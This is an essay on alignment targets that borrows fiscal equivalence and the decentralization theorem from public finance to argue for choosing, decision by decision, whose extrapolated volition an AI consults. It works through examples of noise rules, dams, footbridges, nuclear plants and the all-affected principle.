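# Fiscal equivalence and the decentralization theorem as rules for choosing whose idealized values guide each AI decision

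## Whose idealized values an AI would serve, and the idea of choosing them decision by decision

Fiscal equivalence and the decentralization theorem come from public finance, the branch of economics that studies what governments should provide and who should pay for it. Both concern how large the community that decides a matter should be. Fiscal equivalence is Mancur Olson's 1969 principle that the same people should benefit from a public good, pay for it and decide on it. In the decentralization theorem, Wallace Oates showed in 1972 that, under certain conditions, letting each locality choose its own level of a public good does at least as well as setting one level for everyone. Neither economist was writing about artificial intelligence, but a similar question arises about whose wishes a very capable AI should follow.

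The obvious choice is for an AI to serve its user's wishes, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that aligning one AI with one person leaves out the harm its actions may do to third parties. Serving everybody is also difficult, because people want incompatible things and often ask for things they would later regret. Idealizing people's wishes is a way to deal with the regret, but the incompatibility is harder to resolve.

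### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) defines a person's extrapolated volition as what that person would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more the person they wish to be. He introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request but not get him the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. The last part of the definition covers cases that facts alone do not settle. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In truth Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

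Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same treatment to humankind. The AI would work out what people would want after improvements of this kind, including the influence they would have on one another as they matured together, and would act on what those wishes have in common. Where those wishes do not agree, it would not act. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates this rule with pizza toppings. People would not agree on them, so the AI should not choose them, but it should stop a machine that was about to turn people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that.

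In Yudkowsky's account, agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it needs more agreement to steer towards a more specific future. Wishes also count for less when their extrapolation is unpredictable, when they contradict themselves, or when the idealized person has changed so much that the actual person could not follow the reasoning. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about writing these rules into the design from the start, because requiring compromise at every step could make an early mistake very hard to undo. He treated them instead as features that humanity might want in a finished system.

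### Who goes into the base

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that CEV leaves some parameters open. One is the extrapolation base, the set of people whose extrapolated volitions the AI consults. Bostrom noted that even a base of "everyone" leaves open whether to include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, the unborn, animals and digital minds. Two teams could use the same extrapolation procedure with different bases and build very different AIs.

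Yudkowsky chose all living humans as the people whose idealized values an AI would serve. He argues for this partly through a thought experiment in which terrorists are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. An American programmer could not usefully advise them to consult only Americans, just as they could not usefully advise the programmer to consult only Muslims. Each side could both give and accept the advice to include the whole world. Including everyone also leaves people less to fight over before the AI runs, and it stops the programmers from taking a larger vote than anyone else, which Yudkowsky thinks they don't deserve.

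Arbital argues for extrapolating only living humans partly on the grounds that leaving others out can be corrected later. If the living would on reflection want animals or the dead to count, their extrapolated volitions can bring that about, whereas including animals from the start could lock in a decision that people would come to regret. The entry concedes that the AI's builders could use the same reasoning to extrapolate only themselves, so it relies mainly on a political argument. Living people can support the project, protest against it or fight over it, and "everyone now alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Infants and uncontacted tribes cannot do any of those things, but the entry includes them because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offense, and exceptions would complicate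 a simple boundary.

A commenter on the same entry doubts that the boundary is an obvious choice. Someone rich might propose weights by present influence, someone old-fashioned might want to count every human who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might speak for future generations. Equal weights for the living would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which seems unlikely to keep them from fighting. The objection seriously weakens the claim that one base is obvious. Yet each of the commenter's alternatives is still a single base for all purposes, even though a dispute over a street and a decision about the fate of the species call for different electorates.

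### One street and one river

Suppose a street of 80 households, about 200 people, is considering a rule against loud music after ten at night. Quiet on that street is a public good because one resident's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others, and nobody can provide it to number 12 without also providing it to number 14. It is a local public good, like street lighting, because hardly anyone beyond the street would hear the difference.

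Suppose a town of 20,000 builds a dam on a shared river, and each resident gains the equivalent of $50 a year in power and irrigation. Downstream, 300,000 people each lose $10 a year in water and fish. The town gains $1 million a year, and the people downstream lose $3 million. Their loss is a spillover, a benefit or harm that a group's choice brings to people outside the group. Spillovers can also be welcome, since the same dam might spare the lower valley a flood. If the town alone decides, it builds the dam, though the valley as a whole would be $2 million a year better off without it.

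The footprint of a choice is everyone it affects and how much it affects each of them. The noise rule affects the 200 residents and a few visitors. The dam affects 320,000 people in two groups with opposed interests, and its footprint would be the same if a national border ran between them.

### The proposal and its relatives

Under this proposal, an AI that serves idealized values would consult, for each decision, the extrapolated volitions of only the people affected by that decision. For a noise rule on one street, it would consider what the street's residents would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. For a dam that affects a town and the lower valley, it would consider what the residents of both, taken together, would want under the same conditions.

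Let *e*ᵢ(*c*) be the largest difference that the options in choice *c* make to person *i*. The footprint lists everyone for whom *e*ᵢ(*c*) is above zero, along with each person's value. The decision-specific base, *B*(*c*), is the set of people on that list. CEV as Yudkowsky described it uses the same *B* for every choice.

No exact precedent for this has come to light. The nearest relative is an essay by an AI policy researcher at Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity. Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), asks to whom a personal AI agent should be loyal, and answers that it should have no single master. Krier pictures a set of nested dolls:

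- The outermost is the law, which the state enforces and no user can waive. An agent may not help with fraud, an attack on a hospital's computers or the making of a bioweapon.
- Inside it sits the provider. A company may decline topics that it thinks would harm its brand or its community, and a user who dislikes the policy can go to a competitor.
- At the core is the individual. Within the law and the terms the user has accepted, the agent is that person's advocate, and the user can tune it freely.

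Krier's agent answers to different parties on different matters, which is its main similarity to a decision-specific base. But law, provider and user are standing layers, and their boundaries stay the same even when a choice affects different people. If the user's town wants the dam and the law permits it, the three layers alone give the people downstream no say. Krier relies on agents to bargain on their behalf. Krier's agents also work from a model of the user's actual preferences, which changes as the user does, rather than from an idealized version of the user.

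Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) examines a variant of CEV in which delegates for every extrapolated person negotiate as though a lottery would pick one person's wishes to prevail if talks failed. Yudkowsky later restated the problem with numbers. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that outcome is 100 times as bad for the others as a good future is good. An ordinary person then values the lottery at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, and would do better to accept a future worth nothing, so a tiny minority can extort nearly everything. Cederborg proposes counting a preference about another person only if it amounts to concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it.

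Cederborg's filter excludes certain preferences, while a decision-specific base excludes people, and a small base does not replace the filter. Two malicious people on a street of 200 make up 1% of its residents. If such people are 1% of humanity and live scattered at random, about six in ten streets of that size will have at least two. Cederborg's 2025 follow-up, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, traces the problem to the idea of an AI that serves a group, and the residents of one street are a group. A narrow base would exclude malicious people who live far away but not malicious neighbors, so the proposal probably needs something like Cederborg's filter as well, at least if the members of a base bargain in this way.

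*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a related technical approach that includes everyone but changes how much each person counts. Each person *n* starts with a weight *w*ₙ. When a limit on the harm that the deployed model may do to that person becomes binding, the weight rises to *w*ₙ + *η*ₙ. Influence therefore depends partly on harm, much as it would with a base drawn from the footprint, but nobody's weight drops to zero.

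### What it could gain, and what it must show

One hoped-for gain is less compromise between unlike people. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, observes that as more people join the group an AI serves, the preferences they all share quickly dwindle to abstractions such as justice and welfare, which are too coarse to guide a system. Under the agreement rule, an AI serving a large group would often do nothing. Eight billion idealized people may have no common view on when music should stop in one street, and an AI that consulted all of them would leave the dispute unresolved, while the street's 200 residents might agree quite easily.

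The argument is weaker for CEV than for the AI systems LaCroix has in mind. Yudkowsky expected better information and clearer thinking to dissolve some disagreements, and his test weighs how strongly people wish for or against something, without requiring unanimity. He also wanted CEV to set a few background rules for the world and keep out of the details of people's lives, whereas choosing whose values to use for each decision matters most for an AI that makes many particular decisions.

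The other gain is that fewer outsiders are left out. LaCroix holds that an AI's principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, depend on context and include people the system affects who neither built it nor use it. In predictive policing, where software directs patrols using past arrest data, the communities most affected are the least able to correct the model. A base drawn from the footprint would include them by rule. This would be a large change from an AI that serves its user or its owner, but not from CEV, which already includes everyone.

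That comparison is the proposal's hardest test, because CEV counts strength of preference, so a base of all humankind might leave the street's residents in control anyway. Suppose each of the 200 residents has a preference of strength 1, all on the same side, and each of the other 8 billion people has a preference of strength *s*. If the outsiders' preferences are unrelated to one another, they mostly cancel, leaving a combined strength of roughly *s* times the square root of 8 billion, or about 89,000*s*. The residents will then usually prevail as long as *s* is below about 0.002, and a stranger on another continent would probably not care even that much. But if the outsiders all lean the same way against the residents, their combined strength is 8 billion times *s*, and the residents lose unless *s* is under one forty-millionth.

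A narrow base is therefore useful mainly where opinions about other people's lives are widely shared, as they are about sex, religion and food. Economists would call the resulting discomfort a moral spillover, meaning the displeasure or satisfaction a person takes in how others live when it has no other effect on that person. If moral spillovers count as effects, many private choices affect people all over the world, and the decision-specific base becomes Yudkowsky's again. If they do not count, someone has to justify leaving them out, and the justification has to hold for cruelty to a child behind closed doors as well as for music at midnight. Very small effects raise a similar problem, since almost any choice slightly affects almost everyone. An AI may also have to extrapolate people's idealized values before deciding whom to consult, because it may not otherwise be able to tell how much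 a choice matters to each person by those values.

In his essay, Yudkowsky also answers readers who asked why the AI should not simply give each individual their own extrapolated wish. He replied that this might make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting one. A collective process can decide to hand power to individuals, but individuals who each rule their own affairs have no joint procedure for revising the rules that divide those affairs, so any error the programmers made in dividing them would be permanent. Decision-specific bases face the same danger. The rule that assigns people to a base according to how a decision affects them would be in force before the AI had consulted anyone, and a base the size of a street could not amend it. The natural solution is to first let a wide base adopt, change or reject the rule. That choice affects everyone, so the rule itself would also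 require a base that includes everyone.

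## What Olson's principle and Oates's theorem say

For each AI decision, the rule has to fit the size of the group whose idealized values guide it. Olson and Oates worked on different parts of the same problem for governments.

### Olson's three cases

Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, compared the boundary around the people a public good reaches with the boundary of the government that provides it. The good can reach beyond the government's territory, the territory can extend beyond the area the good reaches, or the two boundaries can coincide.

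Sewage treatment in a riverside town reaches beyond the town. Suppose the town can treat its sewage in up to three stages, and each stage makes the water cleaner both for the town and for people living downstream. The yearly figures are:

| Stage | Cost to the town | Worth to the town | Worth downstream | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 | $135,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
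| 3 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The town builds stage one and stops, because stage two would cost it $60,000 and bring it only $50,000. Stage two would bring $75,000 to the town and the people downstream combined, so together they miss out on a net gain of $15,000 a year. The people downstream get a third of the benefit and pay nothing, but they have no vote in the town and cannot make its council take their share into account. The dam raises the same problem, except that the effect on outsiders is a harm rather than a benefit.

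The usual remedy is a matching grant, in which a central government pays a fixed share of what the locality spends. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) explain in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* that the share should be larger where more of the benefit spills over. A grant of one third would lower the town's cost to $40,000 a stage. The town would then build stage two but still refuse stage three, which costs more than it is worth even when everyone's benefits are counted.

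Now suppose a city of 10,000 voters is considering a footbridge that only the 3,000 voters in one district would use. The bridge costs $300,000, or $30 a voter if everyone pays the same tax. Each of the 3,000 would value it at $150, for a total of $450,000, so it is worth building. But the other 7,000 would pay $30 each and get no benefit, and if everyone votes in their own interest, the bridge loses by 7,000 to 3,000. Majority voting can also approve a bridge that isn't worth building. If 6,000 voters would use the bridge and each valued it at $40, they would each gain $10 and vote it through, though it would cost $60,000 more than it was worth.

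If the district had its own government, the 3,000 voters would each pay $100 for something worth $150 to them, and they would all vote for it. The good and the government would have the same boundary, so the people who pay would be the same people who benefit.

Even so, a matching boundary does not guarantee the right result. Suppose 1,400 of the district's voters valued the bridge at $270 and the other 1,600 at $45. The total is still $450,000, but if everyone paid $100, the 1,600 would vote the bridge down. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, wanted taxes to match benefits for each individual as well as for the group. If each voter paid two-thirds of what the bridge was worth to them ($180 or $30), the tax would still raise $300,000 and everyone would gain more than they paid.

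Olson concluded that every public good with its own boundary needs a separate government with that boundary. Vo (2010) recounts in *The economics of fiscal decentralisation* that Olson wanted the people who receive the benefits to match the people who pay, and called this match fiscal equivalence. His definition does not mention who decides, but the people who pay also decide, because a government's members both pay its taxes and vote on what it does. Feld's fuller version, in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, includes deciding.

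The principle requires a great many governments of different sizes, from very small ones for street lamps to very large ones for nuclear deterrence. Most countries instead have a few layers of government that each handle many services. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* cites a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in which 72% of 135 countries had at least two levels of government below the national one.

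### Benefit areas and perfect correspondence

Musgrave reached much the same conclusion by looking at where people enjoy each service. Services such as street lighting and fire protection can differ from place to place, and each has a benefit area, the territory whose residents benefit from it. Under what Musgrave called the principle of reciprocity, those residents should set the budget for the service and pay for it. Each person would then belong to several overlapping "service clubs", some made up of close neighbors and others of everyone within 10, 100 or 1,000 miles. Musgrave doubted that such a complex system would be desirable even if it were feasible, partly because people could no longer bargain across services.

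He applied the same principle to burdens. If a town funds a park partly by taxing a foreign-owned factory, the owners bear some of the cost, and the town will probably want a bigger park than it would pay for by itself. In Musgrave's ideal system, local taxes would fall on local people. He made an exception for public services that lower the cost of exported goods, because foreign buyers benefit from those services and should pay for them.

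Oates described a similar ideal, perfect correspondence, in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. Under perfect correspondence, the group that sets the level of each public good contains exactly the people who consume it. Oates also assumed that each government knows its members' tastes, tries to maximize their welfare and charges them according to how much they benefit. If private markets are also efficient, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

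### The decentralization theorem and its proof

Oates's theorem concerns a narrower comparison. A country consists of several localities, and each consumes its own supply of some public good. Either each locality has the level that suits it best, or all of them have the same level. Oates worded the result in two slightly different ways, one of which Vo quotes and the other Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*. Together the two wordings contain four conditions:

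- Central provision saves no money, so a given level of the good costs the same in a locality whichever government provides it.
- There are no spillovers, so each locality's supply affects only its own residents.
- Each local government provides the efficient level, at which its residents' total benefits exceed the cost by the most.
- The central government provides one uniform level everywhere.

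Under these conditions, local provision produces at least as much welfare as central provision, and usually more.

To prove it, let *W*ⱼ(*q*) be the welfare that locality *j* gets from level *q*, which is the benefit to its residents minus the cost. Without spillovers, this does not depend on what any other locality has. Without savings from central provision, it does not depend on who provides the good. Let *b*ⱼ be the level that makes *W*ⱼ as large as possible, and let *u* be the central government's uniform level. Locality *j* could have copied the uniform level by choosing *u* for itself, so its best level must be at least as good:

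*W*ⱼ(*b*ⱼ) ≥ *W*ⱼ(*u*) for every locality *j*.

Adding up the localities gives

Σ *W*ⱼ(*b*ⱼ) ≥ Σ *W*ⱼ(*u*),

and local provision is strictly better as soon as *u* falls short of some locality's best. Because the first inequality holds for each locality separately, nobody has to weigh one locality's gain against another's loss.

Suppose one town would like its library open 20 hours a week and another would like 60, and each town loses the equivalent of *d*² dollars a week when the hours are *d* away from its preferred level. The best uniform level is 40 hours, at which each town loses $400 a week compared with choosing its own hours. If the towns preferred 35 and 45 hours, each would lose only $25. The theorem establishes which arrangement is better, but the size of the advantage depends on how much the localities differ.

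The proof needs all four conditions. If central provision saved each town $500 a week, both would be better off with 40 hours. Vo reports the economist Richard Wagner's reply that small governments can buy services from a large producer, which gives them the savings and still lets them choose their own levels. If people used the library in the other town, each town's welfare would also depend on its neighbor's hours, so the fact that each town could copy the uniform level would no longer prove that local choice is at least as good. Local governments also have to choose well. A council that closed the second town's library would leave its residents much worse off than 40 hours would, and Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that Oates simply assumed a benevolent government.

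Finally, a central government that could open one library for 20 hours and the other for 60 would do as well as the two towns. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, notes that Oates excluded this case by definition, because he treated a central government that varied its provision this way as equivalent to a federal system. Oates later gave practical reasons instead, in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002): central officials rarely know what each place wants, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some places more than others.

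### How the two rules differ

Olson and Oates both often favor local decisions, but for different reasons. Olson assumed that voters act in their own interest and asked where to draw boundaries so that this leads to good decisions. Oates took the boundaries as given, assumed that local governments decide well, and compared the result with providing the same level of a public good everywhere. If two towns have identical tastes, Oates's theorem gives neither arrangement an advantage, but Olson would still object to a joint government that taxed both towns for a bridge only one of them used.

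A central government that knew what the footbridge was worth to everyone and maximized the total would build the bridge, which would answer Olson's objection. Oates's objection would still apply if that government had to give every district an identical bridge.

The two rules lead to the same boundary, the edge of a good's benefit area. Without spillovers, Oates's argument can be applied repeatedly, because a locality that splits in two can do at least as well as before. Splitting has to stop when a new border would cut through a good's benefit area, because each half's choices would then affect the other. In the 2002 paper, Oates therefore favored giving each service to the lowest level of government that covers both its benefits and its costs.

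### From jurisdictions to bases

Most of these terms have a counterpart when the decider is an AI that serves idealized values:

| In public finance | With an AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit area | Footprint | Well, though a footprint lists people rather than places and includes those the choice harms |
| Jurisdiction | Extrapolation base | Well, and a base can change with every decision |
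| Voters' preferences | Extrapolated volitions | Partly, since idealized people may care more about outsiders |
| Local provision | A separate narrow base for each group | Well, where each group can have its own outcome |
| One uniform central level | One answer for everyone from a wide base | Only if the AI cannot vary its answer |
| The efficient local level | The option that best serves the base's idealized values | Only if the AI picks the best option instead of waiting for agreement |
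| Savings from central provision | Savings from working out or carrying out one answer for all | Unclear, since one AI could serve many bases |
| Moving to another town | Nothing obvious | People do not usually choose whose footprint they are in |
| The taxpayer | Nothing obvious | Someone still bears the cost |

Olson's first case applies most directly. If the AI consults only the town about the dam, its base is narrower than the footprint and it may ignore the people downstream. Idealizing the town's residents could change this. The people downstream lose three times what the town gains, so the residents would refuse the dam if they valued a dollar lost downstream at more than a third of a dollar of their own. Perhaps better-informed residents would be that considerate. But the people downstream would then depend on the town's goodwill, and the AI would judge their loss by the town's values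 instead of theirs.

Olson's objection to a government that is too large is much weaker here. The 7,000 voters rejected the footbridge because they would have had to pay for it. If the AI consults all of humankind about late music on one street, people on other continents pay nothing for the street's quiet, so they lack that reason to oppose it. They might still oppose it because of moral spillovers, but Olson's example does not depend on those. The case against a wide base must therefore rest mainly on moral spillovers or on Oates's concern that everyone will get the same answer.

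Oates's theorem carries over if each group has its own outcome, no group's outcome affects the others, and serving the groups separately costs no more than serving them together. An AI that consulted each group separately could still give each one the answer that a wide base would have given everyone, so it should do at least as well by each group's idealized values. But this assumes that the AI picks the best option for each base, and under Yudkowsky's agreement rule it might not. Suppose half the residents of a street want music to stop at ten and half at eleven, and all of them prefer either limit to none. An AI that waited for them to agree might set no limit, and a citywide limit of half past ten would then serve them better than a decision based on their values alone.

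To satisfy the theorem's condition on efficient levels, the AI would have to add up the strength of each group's members' idealized preferences and choose the option with the highest total. Economists measure that strength by what people would pay, but this is a poor measure of idealized values, partly because a rich person can offer more than a poor one for something both want equally. The theorem avoids comparisons between groups, but finding each group's best option this way still requires comparing the people within it.

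Another difference is that people can move between towns. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people would choose places whose services suited them, so each community would come to hold people with similar wishes. The evidence for this sorting is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues report a study by Rhode and Strumpf in which communities became more alike over time, the opposite of what sorting predicts. They also report that Eberts and Gronberg found less variation in income within school districts in metropolitan areas with more districts.

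Oates's proof does not require anyone to move, but decentralization helps more when people have sorted themselves by preference. If every street has the same mix of early risers and night owls, the best rule will be about the same everywhere, and separate bases will add little. A footprint groups people only because a choice affects them, and they may have little else in common.

### Who bears the cost

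Some choices, such as a noise rule, need no taxpayer. The rule costs almost nothing to adopt, and it mainly burdens residents who would have liked to play music later. These residents are already in the base. The missing taxpayer matters when the AI uses money, materials or computing power, which may come from its developer, its subscribers or a government.

Suppose a noise barrier costs $60,000 and is worth $200 to each of the street's 200 residents, or $40,000 in total. If they had to pay $300 each, they would decline it. If the AI's developer paid, they would have reason to accept it, even though it would cost $20,000 more than it was worth. Better information alone would not prevent this, because residents who knew the exact cost could still want the barrier at someone else's expense. They would refuse only if their idealized values gave enough weight to whoever was paying.

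The same problem arises when one level of government spends what another collects. Oates argued in 2002 that local governments must pay for any extra spending themselves, with no prospect of a bailout, or their voters will not weigh benefits against costs. Feld reports that participants at a conference that year described Argentina as far from meeting this condition. Its national government collected about 75% of public revenue but did only 53% of public spending, and some provinces that had received large sums for education could not pay their teachers. Argentina was also in a severe economic crisis, so the mismatch was not the only possible cause of the provinces' trouble. In the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, by contrast, voters had to approve any one-off project costing more than 15 million francs, and the law required the canton to balance its current budget. Feld credits the canton's budget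 rules with helping to keep its debt relatively low.

Leaving out the people who pay encourages waste, so an AI could try adding them to the base. They belong to the footprint anyway, since losing money is an effect. But this can recreate the footbridge problem. Suppose a cheaper barrier costs $20,000, is still worth $40,000 to the residents, and would cost each of the developer's 1,000 shareholders $20. If everyone in the base counted equally and followed their own interest, the shareholders would defeat this worthwhile project by 1,000 to 200. Weighting people by what they stand to gain or lose might help, but Olson's solution was to change who pays. If the residents paid $100 each for the barrier, they would all gain and the shareholders would lose nothing.

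A base therefore needs a way to charge its members, or at least a limited budget that they must divide among competing uses. Otherwise, an AI can consult the values of exactly the people who benefit and still leave the cost with someone else. The AI's own limited capacity raises the same problem, because working on one street leaves it less time for others.

Charging the people who benefit also puts poor groups at a disadvantage. The residents of two streets might want a noise barrier equally, but perhaps only those on the richer street could afford one. Musgrave saw the same problem with towns, and held that a federal system cannot work properly unless the central government evens out incomes between people or, as a second-best, resources between communities. For an AI, one solution would be to give every person an equal allowance of its time and resources, which the members of a base could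 pool. Residents of either street would then have to give up other help to get a barrier, but those on the poorer street could get one as easily as those on the richer street.

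## Step one: list the effects of the choice and decide which count

Before an AI can charge the members of a base, or let them pool their allowances, it has to work out the footprint of the choice. Political philosophers have long argued over whom a decision affects, because many of them accept the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). Angell and Huseby point out in *The All Affected Principle* (2020) that a full version must specify whether every interest counts or only weighty ones, and whether the decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect those interests.

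### Drawing up the list

The AI first lists the options, including leaving things as they are. It then predicts what each option would do to each person and how good or bad that would be for them. The gap between a person's best and worst outcomes is their entry in the footprint. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests measuring a person's stake in a political decision the same way.

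Comparing each outcome with the present, though perhaps more natural, can make it impossible to know who is affected until the decision is made. Suppose policy 1 would leave group X 10 units better off than now and group Y 10 units worse off, while policy 2 would give X 5 units and leave Y as it is. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius uses these figures to answer the political philosopher David Miller, who had objected that the decision affects Y only if policy 1 wins, so nobody could tell beforehand whether to include Y. Arrhenius replies that Y has a stake from the start, because the two policies are 10 units apart for Y whichever one wins.

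Measuring the gap also means we don't need to separate harms from missed benefits. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, takes it as clear that only harms can give people a right to take part. If harm means being worse off than now, people downstream of the sewage works would have no say over stage two, because it could only help them. The town would again ignore $25,000 a year of benefits.

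### Goodin's argument for including nearly everyone

Arrhenius imagines the US government choosing where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test over the Nevada desert would reach only Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from a test beside the Mexican border only to Mexicans. The government holds a referendum, and US voters choose the border. If the right to vote belongs to the people the decision actually harms, Mexicans should have voted instead. But they would presumably have chosen Nevada, which would have harmed Americans, so by the same rule Americans should have voted.

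*How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2016) sets out an influential 2007 argument that Robert Goodin built on this kind of puzzle. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. So everyone whom any of the options would affect must have a vote. But whoever writes the list of options can shut people out by omitting the options that would affect them, so everyone whom any possible option would affect must have a vote too. As Lagerspetz notes, a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else, which brings in nearly everybody. Goodin accepted this and concluded that, ideally, nearly everyone on Earth should have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made.

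Applied to an AI, the argument would rule out narrow bases. An hour the AI spent on the street's noise rule could have gone to malaria research, so the base for the noise rule would include everyone at risk of malaria.

Goodin agreed that a worldwide vote on everything might be impractical. He thought the next best arrangement was a limited world government that would hear appeals from people affected by states in which they have no vote. Failing that, international law could make states compensate such people. He was also willing to count only probable effects, but expected this to still leave a very large group of affected people.

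Arrhenius includes everyone with something at stake in the choice at hand, but not people who would have a stake only in some other choice. Alternatively, he would scale each person's influence to the probability that the choice affects them, which would leave most people with almost no influence over most decisions. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, limits the group to people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. This limit works for a town council, which can do only a few things, but a very capable AI could do so many that any useful limit would have to come from its authority.

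Koenig-Archibugi keeps Goodin's principle but argues that earlier decisions shrink the group that later ones can affect. His example is child labor policy. Debates first made children's work an international concern, and the International Labor Organization was chosen to lead on it. The organization then designed a project with India's government and donors, and villages in Uttar Pradesh carried it out. Each stage limits what the next can do and, usually, whom it can affect. An AI could use the same structure. If a wide base has already given every person an equal allowance of the AI's time, the hour that the street spends on its noise rule is no longer available for malaria research, so people at risk of malaria have no stake in how the street uses it. This seems the best of the replies because it addresses Goodin's worry about who sets the options by giving everyone a say at the stage where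 that matters.

Another restriction is to count only weighty effects. Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, states the principle for norms that significantly affect people, and notes that scholars disagree about what "significant" means. A per-person cut-off can miss a large total loss. Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of 50 million people $1 a year and the factory earns its owners $10 million. A cut-off of $2 would exclude all the victims from the base, though together they lose five times what the owners gain. A second test, based on a group's total loss, would include them.

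### Physical effects, prices and risks

Physical effects are the least disputed, though they often fall across a political border from the people who decide. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometers of Barsebäck, a nuclear plant across the water on the south coast of Sweden. Arrhenius points out that Sweden's parliament controlled the plant's location, upkeep and eventual closure. The Danes had hardly any say, although they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

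Suppose a country is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant on its coast and close an old coal-fired one inland. A million people near the coal plant would breathe cleaner air, worth $20 a year to each. Another 20,000 people near the new site would each lose $200 a year to traffic and a spoiled shoreline. If only these effects count, the base has 1,020,000 members and nearly all of them gain.

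Counting effects through prices would enlarge the base. Suppose cheaper electricity would save three million other customers $10 a year each, while the 10,000 owners of competing power stations would lose the same $30 million, or $3,000 each. Including these effects would nearly quadruple the base but add nothing to the total benefit. Economists usually keep price effects apart from spillovers such as smoke, because buyers gain what sellers lose. If price effects always counted, anyone opening a bakery would have to consult the idealized values of competing bakers.

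Ignoring price effects altogether would be too harsh. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, lists the dumping of farm surpluses among the ways states directly affect foreigners. A farmer driven out of business by cheap imported grain may lose as much as one whose fields a factory has poisoned, and the equal gain to better-off shoppers is little comfort. A workable compromise might be to count price effects only when they threaten someone's livelihood.

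Under fiscal equivalence, the people who pay taxes and charges should also decide on them, which is not true of market prices. When Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote. Arrhenius recalls that many people thought regular commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too.

The new plant also carries a small risk of a large harm. Suppose two million people live across the water in another country, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that would cost each of them the equivalent of $500,000. If the AI ignores dangers with a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000, none of them enters the base. If it instead measures stakes by the largest possible loss, they have far more at stake than anyone else. But almost any choice could conceivably lead to disaster for almost anyone, so that measure brings back Goodin's near-universal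 base.

Expected loss, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is a more sensible measure. It puts the neighbors' stake at $5 a year each, or $10 million in total, which keeps them in the base without letting the remote disaster dominate. But it may understate their stake, because someone who would pay $50 a year to be rid of the danger has more than $5 at stake by their own values.

### People not yet born

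Tännsjö argues that the footprint doesn't include people who will live near the plant 300 years from now, even though its waste would stay dangerous for centuries. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he observes that any large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive. After about three centuries, probably nobody alive would have been born if a different policy had been chosen. A future person with a life worth living therefore can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

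Someone who would exist under only one option has no outcome under the other, so there is no gap to measure for the footprint. The AI could assign a value to not existing, but each option would still bring a different population into the base. Who belongs to the base would then depend on the outcome, just as it does when only the people actually harmed may vote.

Tännsjö still thinks careless disposal would be wrong. He believes the explanation has to come from a moral theory such as total utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total well-being it leads to, and not from any particular person's interests. If the AI leaves distant generations out of the base, it will protect them only as far as the idealized values of living people require, though those values might well require a lot. The argument is weaker for choices with small or short-term effects, since many of the people born in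 the next few years would be born either way.

### Whether a stake gives someone a right to decide

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, rejects the assumption made so far that a person with a large enough stake should help to decide. Job applicants have a lot at stake, but nobody thinks they should join the selection committee. When firms compete for a government contract, their employees may gain or lose a lot of money, but they should have no part in awarding the contract. Miller holds that people with interests at stake are entitled to have the decision-makers give those interests due consideration, but are entitled to take part only in some cases. Taking part may not help them much anyway. If everyone followed their own interest, the 20,000 people near the new plant would be in the base and still lose by a million votes to 20,000.

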